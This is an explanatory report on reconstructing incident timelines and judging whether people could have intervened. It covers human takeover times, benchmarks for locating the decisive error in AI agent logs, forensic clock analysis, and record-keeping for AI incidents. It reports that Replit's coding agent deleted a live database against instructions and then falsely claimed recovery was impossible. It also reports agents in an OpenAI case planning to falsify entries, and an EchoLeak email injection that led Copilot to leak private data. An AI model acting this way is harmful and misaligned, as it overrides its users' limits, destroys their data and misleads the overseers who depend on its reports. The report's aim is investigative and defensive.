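Most takeover studies find that a few people take much longer than the rest, which raises the average. Suppose ten comparable drivers need 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, 2.8, 3.6 and 6.8 seconds, including the time their action takes to work. Their average is 2.72 seconds. If the intervention window was 2.6 seconds, the average gives a margin of −0.12 seconds, although seven of the ten would have acted in time. If the window was 3 seconds, the margin is +0.28 seconds, although two would have been too late.

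With the whole distribution, an investigator can report the share of comparable people who would have acted in time. This also makes it easier to account for clock errors. If the window was between 2.4 and 3 seconds, six to eight of these ten drivers would have acted in time. The investigator would still have to decide what share is high enough to say that someone should have acted, but readers could see that choice and dispute it.

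Published averages can also leave out the slowest people. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* analysed trials in which the automation failed without warning. Drivers took over before the end of the test in 85.6% of these trials, and the rest had no takeover time to include. If the experiment with our ten drivers had ended after five seconds, the average of the nine recorded times would have been only 2.27 seconds.

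Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and warned that car makers who plan around the average takeover time will leave slower drivers too little time. They also noted that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. One set of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers averaged only 1.14 seconds. *ViE-Take*, a collection of data on takeovers, reports reaction times spread evenly around the average, so investigators shouldn't assume the same pattern everywhere. It measured reaction time only until the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel, which may be why it didn't find the usual long delays.

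Some researchers have treated the average as a minimum. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios in Real-Vehicle Testing* describes 2.72 seconds as roughly the least time a driver needs to take over safely, although many drivers respond faster. This mistake doesn't affect its main finding, because the two cars in its tests warned the driver only about half a second before they left their lane, less than even the fastest average in the 2019 review.

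### Reducing the bias

An investigator can therefore get every recorded time right and still misjudge whether someone could have intervened. Hindsight can make a weak cue look clear, slow motion can make a short interval seem long, and an average can make the time needed to act look more certain than it is.

Warning people about hindsight bias does little. Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed earlier attempts and found that warnings, rewards for accuracy and requests to try harder had all failed. In their own experiment, the judge told one group of students that hindsight is always "20/20" and asked them to think of other ways events might have gone. They held the city liable about as often as students who didn't get the instruction. With about 25 students in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but it gives courts little reason to rely on such an instruction.

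Asking people to consider other outcomes seems to work better when they have to write their answers down. In the earlier studies that had some success, participants gave reasons why other outcomes could have occurred or listed facts that supported those outcomes. Kamin and Rachlinski suggested that courts could require jurors to do this on the verdict form. An investigator could do much the same by writing down, for each warning, the harmless explanations that were plausible at the time.

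It may also help to judge each moment using only what the person could see then. Salmen and colleagues found that people lowered their estimates when asked to judge without hindsight, even after first judging with it. This suggests that people can set aside some of what they learned afterwards, though not necessarily all of it, so their estimates may still be too high.

The most reliable remedy is to hide the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski discussed a proposal to split trials, so that jurors would decide whether the precautions were reasonable before learning what happened. They thought this might be the only way to remove the bias completely, but saw large practical problems. Jurors would probably guess that something had gone wrong, because otherwise there would be no case.

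Investigators have more freedom than courts to experiment. They could show the alert of 27 June to security staff at other companies, mixed with similar alerts that proved harmless, and ask which ones justified stopping a test. If nearly everyone picked that alert, the criticism of OpenAI's responders would be much better supported. But many security experts now know about the attack on Hugging Face and might recognise the alert. People who know they are in an exercise may also be more suspicious than staff on an ordinary shift. Either problem could make the responders look worse than they deserve.

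## How well AI systems find the decisive step in a log

The experiments on hindsight and slow motion tested people, but AI systems now do much of the reading. The AI agents that read most of the transcripts in the OpenAI case made serious mistakes, though one investigation can't show how often that happens. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often AI models make such mistakes by giving them the logs of failed runs and asking which step caused the failure.

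### A claim about what would have happened

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set the task that most later work has followed. They built Who&When, a collection of logs from systems in which several AI agents share a job. One agent might search the web, for example, while another does calculations. Each turn by an agent is a step. An AI model reads the log of a failed run, then names the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success.

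Suppose *F* is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let *τ* be the run that happened, and *τ*ₜ the run that would have followed if the agent had acted correctly at step *t* instead of making an error. The decisive step is then:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which *F*(*τ*) = 1 and *F*(*τ*ₜ) = 0

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Who&When in which agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table of rankings. At step 16, another compared the lists but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and used the eleventh film instead. The answer at step 19 was five, when it should have been six.

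The table was right, so there was nothing to correct at step 12. Correcting either the comparison at step 16 or the answer at step 19 would have made the run succeed, and step 16 is the decisive step because it came first.

Nobody observed a run in which the agent compared the lists correctly, so we can only infer that it would have succeeded. The inference is safe in this case because little remained except to report the count. With thirty more steps to take, the agents might have made another mistake, or noticed the original one and fixed it. AI models can also give different outputs from the same starting point. If the corrected run would have succeeded seven times out of ten, it isn't clear whether the error was decisive.

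The decisive step isn't necessarily the irreversible step. The film count could still have been corrected at any point up to step 19. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition closer to the irreversible step: the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to check facts, the paper attributes the failure to the checker, because the system could have recovered until then. Under the rule in Who&When, the decisive step would normally be the invention. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree on everything that happened in a run and still name different steps.

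An investigator who wants to know whether a person could have intervened can use the first definition to find roughly where the trouble began, and the second to find when the system missed its last chance to recover. But neither definition identifies the cue, and step counts don't measure elapsed time, so even a perfect answer would supply only part of what the investigator needs to calculate a margin.

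### How far human experts agree

Who&When contains 184 logs from 127 systems. Three people annotated the logs, and Zhang and colleagues report that the annotators were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their annotations.

Part of the problem is that Who&When records what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues judged that this makes it impossible to identify the decisive step reliably in at least 21% of the logs. An AI model could still match the official answer in those cases, but partly by luck.

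Chen and colleagues then built their own collection, TraceElephant, of 220 failed runs with complete inputs. They measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. This agreement is fairly good, but experts with the full logs still often disagreed before discussing the difficult cases.

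Experts seem to agree much less when they can name as many steps as they like. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three experts to mark every step they thought had contributed to a failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of this disagreement probably reflects how strict each expert was, but some of it was about what the agents should have done. For example, one analyst might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that started by writing code.

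According to In and colleagues, AI models score low because the tests accept only one answer, not because the models lack ability. This is partly convincing, since a test with one official answer will mark some reasonable answers wrong. But a test that gives credit for any step an expert marked is also easier. An AI model that finds a plausible contributing error may still miss the one that mattered most, and a court or regulator deciding who should answer for the harm would care about the difference.

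### From one in seven to about half

In the original tests, Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of questioning an AI model:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops when it finds the decisive error.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the remaining half.

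The best average accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent, when models read the whole log at once, and 14.2% for naming the step, when they went through the log step by step. On the longest logs, the models almost never found the right step.

Results improved considerably in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng and colleagues) describes a new method and tests it on all of Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on logs from Who&When with only simple instructions.

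| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best original results | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short logs, five commercial models from 2026 (Zheng and colleagues) | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long logs, same five models (Zheng and colleagues) | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Who&When, all logs, best model with the new method (Deng and colleagues) | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant, full logs (Chen and colleagues) | 65.9% | 30.3% |

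The 52.7% appears to be the best published result for finding the exact step on the whole of Who&When. Better models explain part of the progress, since the commercial models did much better than the 2025 models without any special method. But they still struggled with long logs, which average 29 steps, compared with 9 for the short ones. The percentages are consistent with a test on 63 short logs and 28 long ones. If so, the best of these models found the step in only four more long logs than the worst, which is too small a difference to be a good basis for choosing a model.

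#### What the new method adds

Deng and colleagues compared the method with seven others using the same models, which makes its effect easier to isolate. With the model GLM-5.2, the new method found the right step 52.7% of the time, compared with 43.5% for the best earlier method, 27.2% for going through the log step by step, and 17.9% for reading it all at once.

It works as follows:

1. An AI model links steps that depend on each other, such as a request and its result, or a retrieved number and the calculation that uses it.
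2. If the log is long, the method divides it into segments. The model reads one segment in full, with summaries of the others.
3. The model marks steps that may contain errors, then traces where each error came from and what it affected later.
4. The model compares the candidates and asks whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point, and whether this would have led to success.

Like the causal order that Lamport described, the links record which steps could have influenced which. They are less certain, though, because an AI model infers many of them from the text. The last stage is still a judgment about what would have happened, since the method never runs the corrected version.

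The new method's advantage is mainly in precision. When an answer counts as right if it is within three steps of the official one, giving DeepSeek-V4-Pro the whole log at once scored 72.8%, slightly better than the new method's 69.0% with the same model. But this is weak evidence that the simpler approach can find the right part of a log too long for a person to read, because about two-thirds of the logs in Who&When are short. In a log of nine steps, always choosing the fifth would be within three steps of any error from the second to the eighth.

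#### Fuller logs and planted errors

More complete logs also help. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the system description from their logs, the share of decisive steps identified correctly fell from 30% to 17%. Letting the AI judge rerun the system from a suspicious step raised the share from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more logs out of 220. In these tests, the judge had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, accuracy fell to 26.1%, or 27.6% with reruns.

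AI systems score highest on *Who&When Pro*, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its developers took successful runs, replayed each one exactly up to a chosen step, then planted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure. This avoids much of the uncertainty about what would have happened without the error, because that run really took place.

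On 300 text logs from this collection, the method of Deng and colleagues found the exact step 80.3% of the time. But the collection seems to be much easier than Who&When: when the same model simply read the whole log at once, it scored 69.7% on this collection and 17.9% on Who&When. A planted error may stand out more than a natural one, and it is a single clear mistake, whereas real failures can have several causes. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because models already found nearly all the errors in them.

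Some of the files also contain information, left over from building the collection, that reveals where the errors are. *BLADE* (2026) had to remove it, and any test that left it in could overstate how well models read logs. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to how an AI model would do on the records of a real accident.

### Whether a second run gives the same answer

An investigator who asks an AI model the same question twice may get two different answers. Several groups have repeated their tests, but most report only whether the average score changed.

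*Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 four times on 148 logs from another collection, TRAIL. With a single prompt, the model's accuracy on the stricter of two measures ranged from 12.9% to 15.2%. In *DCFA* (2026), average accuracy barely changed over three runs with the models set to vary their output as little as possible.

These results are more reassuring for someone comparing methods than for an investigator with one log. Two runs could have the same average score even if one was right about half of the logs and the other was right only about the other half.

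A more relevant comparison comes from In and colleagues, who ran GPT-5.1 several times on the same logs and measured how often the runs disagreed about which steps had contributed to the failure. The runs disagreed substantially, though much less than different models did. Each run could name any number of steps, and the researchers had set the model to vary its output. The same model might be more consistent if it had to name one decisive step and its output were set to vary less.

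Combining answers can help. In and colleagues scored the models' rankings of the steps, with 1 meaning a perfect match with the experts' combined ranking. On long logs, the best single model scored 0.44 when run three times, and the best mix of three models scored 0.50. The improvement is modest, and several models could still make the same mistake. Disagreement is probably more informative than agreement. If five runs name three different steps, an investigator has good reason to read the log before relying on any of them.

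### Language models and forensic timelines

Logs of AI agents are mostly in everyday language, but investigators also need to read the records of ordinary computers, where one click can produce dozens of technical entries. In *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset*, Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025) proposed a standard way to test language models on these records. They presented it at the DFRWS digital forensics conference that November.

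To create a timeline they could check against known events, the researchers recorded the screen of a Windows 11 computer while a user downloaded the Firefox browser, searched for information about a type of hacking attack and shut the computer down. Plaso, a standard forensic program, then extracted a timeline from the computer's disk. The full timeline was too long for ChatGPT-4o, the model they tested, so they gave it about 2,000 lines.

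The model was scored on three tasks, with and without extra help. One of the measures, BLEU, compares an answer's wording with that of the correct answer and gives 1 for an exact match.

| Task | Help provided | BLEU without help | BLEU with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding entries that contain a given term | The search command | 0.847 | 1.000 |
| Finding suspicious events | A list of keywords and the events they indicate | 0.147 | 0.945 |
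| Summarising technical entries as one user action | A program that produces the summary | 0.077 | 0.999 |

The model did very well when given help that included most of the solution. It produced the summaries by running an existing program. Studiawan and colleagues acknowledge that this tests whether the model can follow instructions and use forensic software, rather than whether it understands the events. Those skills are still useful, since an investigator can check and rerun the code the model writes.

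The low scores are harder to interpret. BLEU doesn't measure meaning, so an answer that describes the right event in different words can score badly. Without a keyword list, the model searched for words such as "delete" and "malware", which didn't match the expected answer but would be a reasonable start in a real investigation. A wrong answer can also score well, which may be a more serious problem for timelines. If the model copied a long entry correctly except for one digit of the time, the score would barely fall, but that digit could change the order of two events.

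The test was deliberately simple, with one user and one computer. Nobody had altered the records, and the model didn't have to combine timestamps from clocks set differently. ChatGPT-4o is also well behind the models of late 2026. The scores are therefore less useful than the method and the public dataset, which others can use to repeat the test with newer models and harder timelines.

### Agents' accounts of their own actions

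An investigator can ask the agent what it did and why, rather than search a log for the decisive step. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. The agent deleted his live database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

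When Lemkin then tried to find out whether he could get the data back, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback function could not restore databases. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports instead that he recovered the data manually. His own posts are probably the better source on how he recovered it, but in both accounts the data was recoverable.

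There was still time to act after the deletion, although the agent's reply implied that the deletion was the irreversible step. If Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, or had let it build a new database over the old one, its false claim could have helped make the loss permanent.

He could have checked the claim without knowing how the agent worked. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation said rollback covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, so the agent had reported that correctly but was wrong about recovery.

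The agent's explanation of why it acted is much harder to check. When Lemkin pressed it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment", according to Tom's Hardware. The article also describes the agent as having lied and tried to cover up what it had done. Fortune reports that Lemkin considered a simpler explanation for the statement about rollback, that the agent didn't know about the recovery options. A transcript showing whether the agent had looked at the documentation before it replied would help to distinguish a lie from a lack of knowledge. Nothing in the published exchange shows that anything like panic led to the deletion. A model can produce a plausible confession from just a record of a disaster and a user's demand for an explanation.

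Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence, because that text is part of the model's input when it chooses the action, but it can still be incomplete. Experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that what a model writes may leave out relevant information it has processed. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to find the decisive step from a model's internal activity while it read a log. For a small model, Qwen 7B, the written answers were right for at most about 14% of short logs, while the probe was right for about 48%.

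The probe had an advantage because the researchers trained it on logs with the correct step marked. It may have learned where errors usually occur in these logs, as well as using information already in the model. But the researchers also strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the error and the parts that produced the answer. This raised the accuracy of the written answers to about 30%, which is good evidence that the model contained useful information missing from its earlier answers.

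These small models were judging other agents' logs, so the results don't show how often a large model's reasoning misstates why it took its own actions. They do give investigators a reason to check a model's stated reasons against other evidence. In the OpenAI case, for example, the agents' written plans to falsify entries are much more reliable evidence than the Replit agent's statement that it "panicked", because the next log entry could have contradicted the plans.

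## How investigators can test a timeline

An expert or an AI model that names the decisive step in a log has made a claim, and other people need a way to check it. The same is true of every time, order and margin in a reconstruction. Researchers in digital forensics have developed methods for catching particular kinds of error, and investigators can combine them in eight steps:

| Step | Error it can catch | Error that can remain |
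|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the records | Loss through later deletion or overwriting | Records lost before anyone copied them |
| 2. List the sources and their gaps | Treating a missing entry as proof that nothing happened | A source nobody knew about |
| 3. Measure the clock offsets | Events in the wrong order or wrongly spaced | An offset that has changed since the accident |
| 4. Give each event an earliest and a latest time | A verdict based on false precision | Limits that are too narrow |
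| 5. Mark facts and inferences apart | A guess that readers take for a record | A record that is itself false |
| 6. Look for contradictions | An account that the system's rules make impossible | A false account that fits the rules |
| 7. Have a second team rebuild the sequence | Mistakes in selecting or interpreting entries | Errors in records that both teams used |
| 8. Publish each revision with its reason | Changes that readers miss or can't assess | A mistake nobody has found |

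Investigators don't always follow these steps in order, because a contradiction at step 6 may mean rechecking a clock they thought they had measured.

### Preserving the records and listing the gaps

Breitinger and colleagues look for errors that arise during the event, in the delay before someone preserves the data, in building the timeline, and in reasoning from it. If a timeline contains no alarm, there may have been none, the alarm may not have been recorded, the record may have been lost, or the program that built the timeline may not have been able to read the type of file that held it.

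Investigators can test these explanations separately. They can read the logging settings, find out how long the system keeps its entries, and run a different program on the same data. But there has been little research on how long particular traces survive, so investigators may still not know whether an entry disappeared or never existed. They should also keep a copy of the software that wrote the log, because a later version may give the same entry a different meaning.

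The framework can guide investigators to possible errors, but its success rate is unknown. Breitinger and colleagues collected the errors by hand, using only the first two pages of Google Scholar results for each search. They also assume that nobody at the investigating body or the makers of its tools would tamper with the evidence. This assumption is less safe when a company investigates its own system, as Fujitsu and OpenAI did.

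### Testing a clock's past

Investigators can usually measure a clock's current error easily, but even a careful laboratory measurement may reveal little about the time the device showed during an accident. In tests described in Forensic Focus' *The Reliability Of Clocks As Digital Evidence Under Low Voltage Conditions*, every method of documenting the time on a device was precise to within four seconds, but one of the phones jumped 8 to 12 years into the future after nine or ten seconds at low voltage. Schatz, Mohay and Clark (2006), in *A correlation method for establishing provenance of timestamps in digital evidence*, also considered it a challenge to establish that a computer's clock had behaved consistently while it was running.

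Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024) suggested using time anchors, which are records that contain both the device's own time and a time from another source. For example, a computer might save a web page at 14:03:20 by its own clock, along with the server's record of sending it at 14:03:05. If the server's clock was right and delivery was almost instant, the computer's clock was 15 seconds fast at that moment. The outside investigators at OpenAI relied on similar moments to estimate when agents acted.

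Sometimes there is no time from outside. Willassen, in *Hypothesis-Based Investigation of Digital Timestamps*, proposed two tests for this situation. They start from a clock hypothesis, a claim about when someone or something adjusted the clock and by how much. In its simplest form, if *o*(*t*) is the clock's offset at the true time *t*, the clock shows:

*c*(*t*) = *t* + *o*(*t*)

To test a hypothesis about how a clock behaved, the investigator uses it to convert the timestamps into true times, then checks whether any effect comes before its cause. Suppose a program numbers its log entries as it writes them, and entry 101 has the time 14:00 but entry 102 has 13:20. The hypothesis that the clock ran without adjustment fails, because entry 102 would come 40 minutes before entry 101. The hypothesis that someone set the clock back an hour between the entries passes, with the entries 20 minutes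 apart. The hypothesis that someone set it back two hours also passes, with the entries 80 minutes apart.

The method can therefore rule out a clock history without identifying the true one. It can't detect a constant offset, because that leaves the order of events unchanged. It also can't expose a forger who keeps all the false times consistent, a limit that Heinzl and Nissl also note. In *Methods for Enhancement of Timestamp Evidence in Digital Investigations*, Willassen (2008) tested the approach by asking people to backdate a document, and his program produced evidence of the backdating. Someone who knew how the program worked might have been harder to catch.

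### Earliest and latest times

A computer with a correct clock can still record an action late. James and Jang (2017), in *Update Thresholds of More Accurate Time Stamp for Event Reconstruction*, studied how long 25 Windows computers took to update the file times associated with opening a web browser. For Internet Explorer, the average was 27.4 seconds, and they set an upper limit, *θ*, of 61 seconds, two standard deviations above the average. If *t*₁ is the oldest of the related timestamps and *t*₂ the newest, the user opened the browser between *t*₂ − *θ* and *t*₁. For example, if those timestamps are 14:00:20 and 14:00:50, the user opened the browser between 13:59:49 and 14:00:20.

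The computers ran Windows XP or Windows 7, so investigators should not apply these figures to modern machines. The limit is also too short to be a strict bound, because delays apparently ran up to 76 seconds. With a 76-second limit, the earliest possible time in the example moves back to 13:59:34. The delay could matter a great deal to someone accused of reacting too slowly, because a prompt response may not leave its first trace until half a minute later.

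Once investigators have a range for each event, they need rules for comparing the ranges. *A complete formalized knowledge representation model for advanced digital forensics timeline analysis* (Chabot, Bertaux and colleagues, 2019) uses Allen's algebra, a set of relations between intervals such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". The model uses intervals both for how long an event lasted and for uncertainty about when it happened. Anyone calculating a margin should distinguish the two, since a payment that took 20 seconds to leave is different from one that left at an unknown moment in a 20-second window. Chabot and colleagues also assume that somebody has already corrected the timestamps, so their model can't reveal a wrong clock.

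#### A receipt that settles the verdict

Suppose a warning about a payment appeared between 10:00:05 and 10:00:15. The payment left the bank between 10:00:40 and 10:01:00, and a clerk needed 30 seconds to stop it. The limits of the intervention window are:

shortest window = 10:00:40 − 10:00:15 = 25 seconds

longest window = 10:01:00 − 10:00:05 = 55 seconds

The margin is between −5 and +25 seconds, so investigators can't yet tell whether the clerk had time. Then they find a receipt showing that the bank's system approved the payment at 10:00:50. The payment couldn't leave without approval, so it left after that time. This narrows the window to between 35 and 55 seconds and the margin to between +5 and +25, so the clerk had time.

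Investigators can also work out in advance which evidence would be worth looking for:

| New information, without the receipt | Window (seconds) | Margin (seconds) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning appeared before 10:00:08 | 32 to 55 | +2 to +25 | There was time |
| The warning appeared after 10:00:08 | 25 to 52 | −5 to +22 | Open |
| The payment left before 10:00:50 | 25 to 45 | −5 to +15 | Open |

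Even with the receipt, the verdict holds only if the clerk needs no more than 35 seconds. If some competent clerks need 40 seconds, the verdict is uncertain again.

Even when the verdict is open, one answer can be much more likely than the other. If every time within the original ranges were equally likely and the two times were independent, the clerk would have had enough time in about 94% of cases. That estimate might be good enough for a bank deciding whether to change its procedures, but it is a poor basis for blaming the clerk, because the ranges alone give no reason to think that every time within them was equally likely.

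### Checking an account against the machine's rules

Investigators can sometimes reject an account without using any times, because the machine could not have ended up in the state in which they found it. James, Gladyshev and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Evidence using Formal Event Reconstruction*, extended a method that Gladyshev and Patel had published in 2004. It treats a system as a finite-state machine, with a set *Q* of possible states, a set Σ of possible events, and a rule *δ* that gives the next state:

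*δ*: *Q* × Σ → *Q*

The original method works backwards from the final state and keeps only the paths that fit what witnesses observed. James and colleagues instead compare the sequences the machine could have gone through with those that fit a witness's statement. If no sequence is in both sets, the statement conflicts with the model.

One example is a dispute about a shared printer. Alice says she never used it, and Bob says she did. The printer puts each new job in the first free place in a list and prints the first waiting job. It then marks that job as deleted, which frees the place but keeps the owner's name. Each user can have only one job waiting. The list started empty, and the administrator found deleted jobs from Bob in the first two places.

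If Bob had been the only user, all his jobs would have gone into the first place, because each had to finish before he could send another. A job of his could go into the second place only while someone else's job was waiting in the first. Alice was the only other user, so one of her jobs must have been there. Bob must then have printed again, replacing her name with his.

James and colleagues go too far in concluding that Alice was lying. The model shows that the printer accepted a job under her name, but someone else could have sent it from her computer. At Lepton, too, the reversal carried the postmaster's ID, although he hadn't made it. The conclusion also depends on the manufacturer having described the printer correctly.

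The method's main practical problem is the number of states. Each place in the list can be empty or hold a waiting or deleted job from either user, so two places have 25 possible states and ten have almost ten million. James and colleagues accept that this makes even simple real systems hard to model. A vague statement doesn't help because it excludes few sequences, and Bob's claim that both users had used the printer excluded none.

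Investigators could still model a small part of a system that matters to the verdict, such as the rules for recalling a payment. That could show whether a payment was already irreversible when the bank approved it.

### Marking facts and inferences apart

A forensic program may report that "a Google search occurred" when it has found only data consistent with a search. Breitinger and colleagues want researchers and toolmakers to separate extracted times, which are facts about the data, from inferred events, which are working hypotheses.

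Heinzl and Nissl go further. They argue that a timestamp is only a value, and that investigators need a time model to know what it means and what they can infer from it. Such a model has five parts:

1. The unit of time, and how to treat events with equal timestamps.
2. What each source's timestamps mark, and how wrong its clock may be.
3. How late a record can arrive.
4. What establishes the order of events.
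5. When a conclusion becomes final.

Investigators can ask how people and programs were identified across machines, and which records an attacker could have changed. Suppose the records show a program on computer A reading a file of credentials, a later login to computer B from A's address, and B then sending data out. These entries don't establish that the login used a credential from that file or that the outgoing data came from A, so they don't prove that an attacker stole a credential from A and used it to take A's data out through B. The order of the file read and the login is also uncertain unless the two computers' clocks agree closely enough.

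Investigators could publish a timeline with log entries in one column and their inferences in another, along with the assumption behind each inference. Readers could then dispute an inferred link between credentials while accepting the recorded login.

However, a stated assumption can still be false, and the review includes no experiment on whether investigators make fewer mistakes when they use an explicit time model. It does show that researchers often skip this work. Of 38 papers on intrusion detectors that Heinzl and Nissl checked, 28 either trusted the recorded evidence or did not consider tampering with it. None specified which conclusions would still hold if records were missing, late or forged.

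### A second team and a list of revisions

There is little evidence for using a second team. Breitinger and colleagues mention that having at least two people review the findings can reduce errors and bias, but they call for more research on this practice. An independent rebuild should catch more than a review, because the second team starts from the preserved records without seeing the first team's conclusions. That team would probably notice a mistake like the one at OpenAI, where an AI agent left a large amount of data out of a chart.

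Two teams can agree and both be wrong. If both had used only Credence at Lepton, both would probably have blamed the postmaster. Agreement is much stronger evidence when the teams use different records. Hugging Face and OpenAI did this, and each found the same server name and storage account in its own investigation.

When an account changes, investigators should publish the old version, the new one and the reason. The list for the payment might look like this:

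| Version | Change | Reason | Margin (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First account | – | −5 to +25 |
| 2 | Payment left after 10:00:50, not 10:00:40 | New evidence: the approval receipt | +5 to +25 |
| 3 | Payment left after 10:00:44 | Corrected time: the clock behind the receipt may have been 6 seconds fast | −1 to +25 |

The verdict is open again in the third version, and the list of changes shows readers why. In the Tempe case, one line in such a list would have explained why the NTSB moved the software's recognition of the emergency from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds before impact. The list should also include the records investigators are still waiting for, so readers know which conclusions are provisional.

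### The records an agent investigation needs

An AI agent's behaviour can depend on its training, its instructions, its tools and the text it reads. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an incident into system factors (such as training and supporting software), contextual factors (such as the task and tools) and "cognitive errors". Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and the term isn't meant to imply a human-like mind.

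Investigators need three kinds of information to find out which causes contributed to an incident. Some of it is too sensitive to publish, so Ezell and colleagues distinguish what belongs in an incident report from what companies should keep for investigators.

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the models and other components, including written reasoning, with timestamps and identifiers |
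| System documentation and access | The exact version, public documents and non-sensitive settings | Training and design documents, a history of changes, and secure access to the same version |
| Tools | Each tool's name and version, and the actions it allowed | What the agent tried to do with it, the results and errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, in which an email containing hidden instructions could make the AI assistant reveal private data. Public information shows that the software around the model failed to block the instructions. It doesn't show whether the model mistook them for the user's request or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the logs and the model's written reasoning, although that reasoning can be incomplete.

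OpenAI's outside investigators lacked two items on the list: times for most individual actions and access to the research prototype. Investigators with access to the same model can rerun an incident under controlled conditions, although a rerun shows what the agent can do rather than what it did.

Storage costs and privacy are reasons not to keep every record. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies set a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and keep records longer for agents in riskier settings. An extension only helps if somebody recognises the incident before the default period ends. If OpenAI had deleted its test records after 30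 days, the ones from the 27 June alert would have been gone by the end of July.

The framework is better suited to explaining what an agent did than to judging whether a person could have stopped it. To judge that, investigators also need to know which alerts staff saw, when they saw them and who had authority to act. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) address part of this need in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* by asking organisations to preserve records of their oversight structures and of how staff approve or escalate decisions.

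### How much to check before publishing

Careful reconstruction is slow, and other people may be at risk in the meantime. Some laws therefore require companies to notify the authorities within days. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act gives companies 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. By comparison, the NTSB took 67 days to publish its preliminary report on the Tempe crash, and OpenAI published its technical report 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

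An early report can meet these deadlines if investigators don't try to settle too much in it. It can describe the harm, list the known records and explain how others can protect themselves. Hugging Face's first notice did this fairly well. Early reports should usually leave open judgments such as whether a crash was avoidable. Tempe's police chief gave her view on that question before anyone had tested what a driver could see.

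A company may use an unfinished investigation as a reason to withhold embarrassing facts. If OpenAI had found the connection in time, it could have disclosed in July that an alert had come on 27 June, without deciding whether its staff should have stopped the test. Publishing the date of the next update would also make it harder for a company to delay indefinitely.

Investigators should check more carefully when a plausible error could change the verdict. Errors of a few minutes couldn't change the verdict on whether OpenAI had time to stop its tests. At the bank, the receipt left a margin of only five seconds in the worst case, so it was worth checking the clock behind its timestamp before anyone blamed the clerk.

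## Logs designed for later reconstruction, and the laws that require them

In the bank example, investigators could narrow the clerk's margin only because there happened to be a receipt. Engineers can make later investigations much easier by deciding in advance which times an investigator will need. Most logs serve other purposes, such as finding software faults, so they tend to include a lot of detail about the machine but very little about the person watching it.

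### What the log has to hold

To judge whether a person could have intervened, an investigator needs four kinds of information.

| Question | What to record | What a thinner log leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Each command, its exact inputs and its result, including failed and repeated attempts | A database query without its inputs doesn't show whose data the system read |
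| On whose authority? | What started the action, whose account it used, and who approved it under which rule | A user ID alone may show only who was logged on, as at Lepton |
| What was the person shown, and when? | The exact warning, when it appeared on the screen and when the person opened it | The system may have created a warning minutes before anyone could see it |
| When did each action take effect? | When the action started, when it became irreversible and when it finished, with the same times for any attempt to stop it | A single "completed" time may fall after the last chance to act |

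*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how an incomplete log can hinder an investigation. In its example, a company's AI agent reads customer records and then emails private information to the wrong person. The log shows both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those entries, an investigator can't tell whether the agent bypassed a rule and wouldn't know that someone had a chance to stop the second email.

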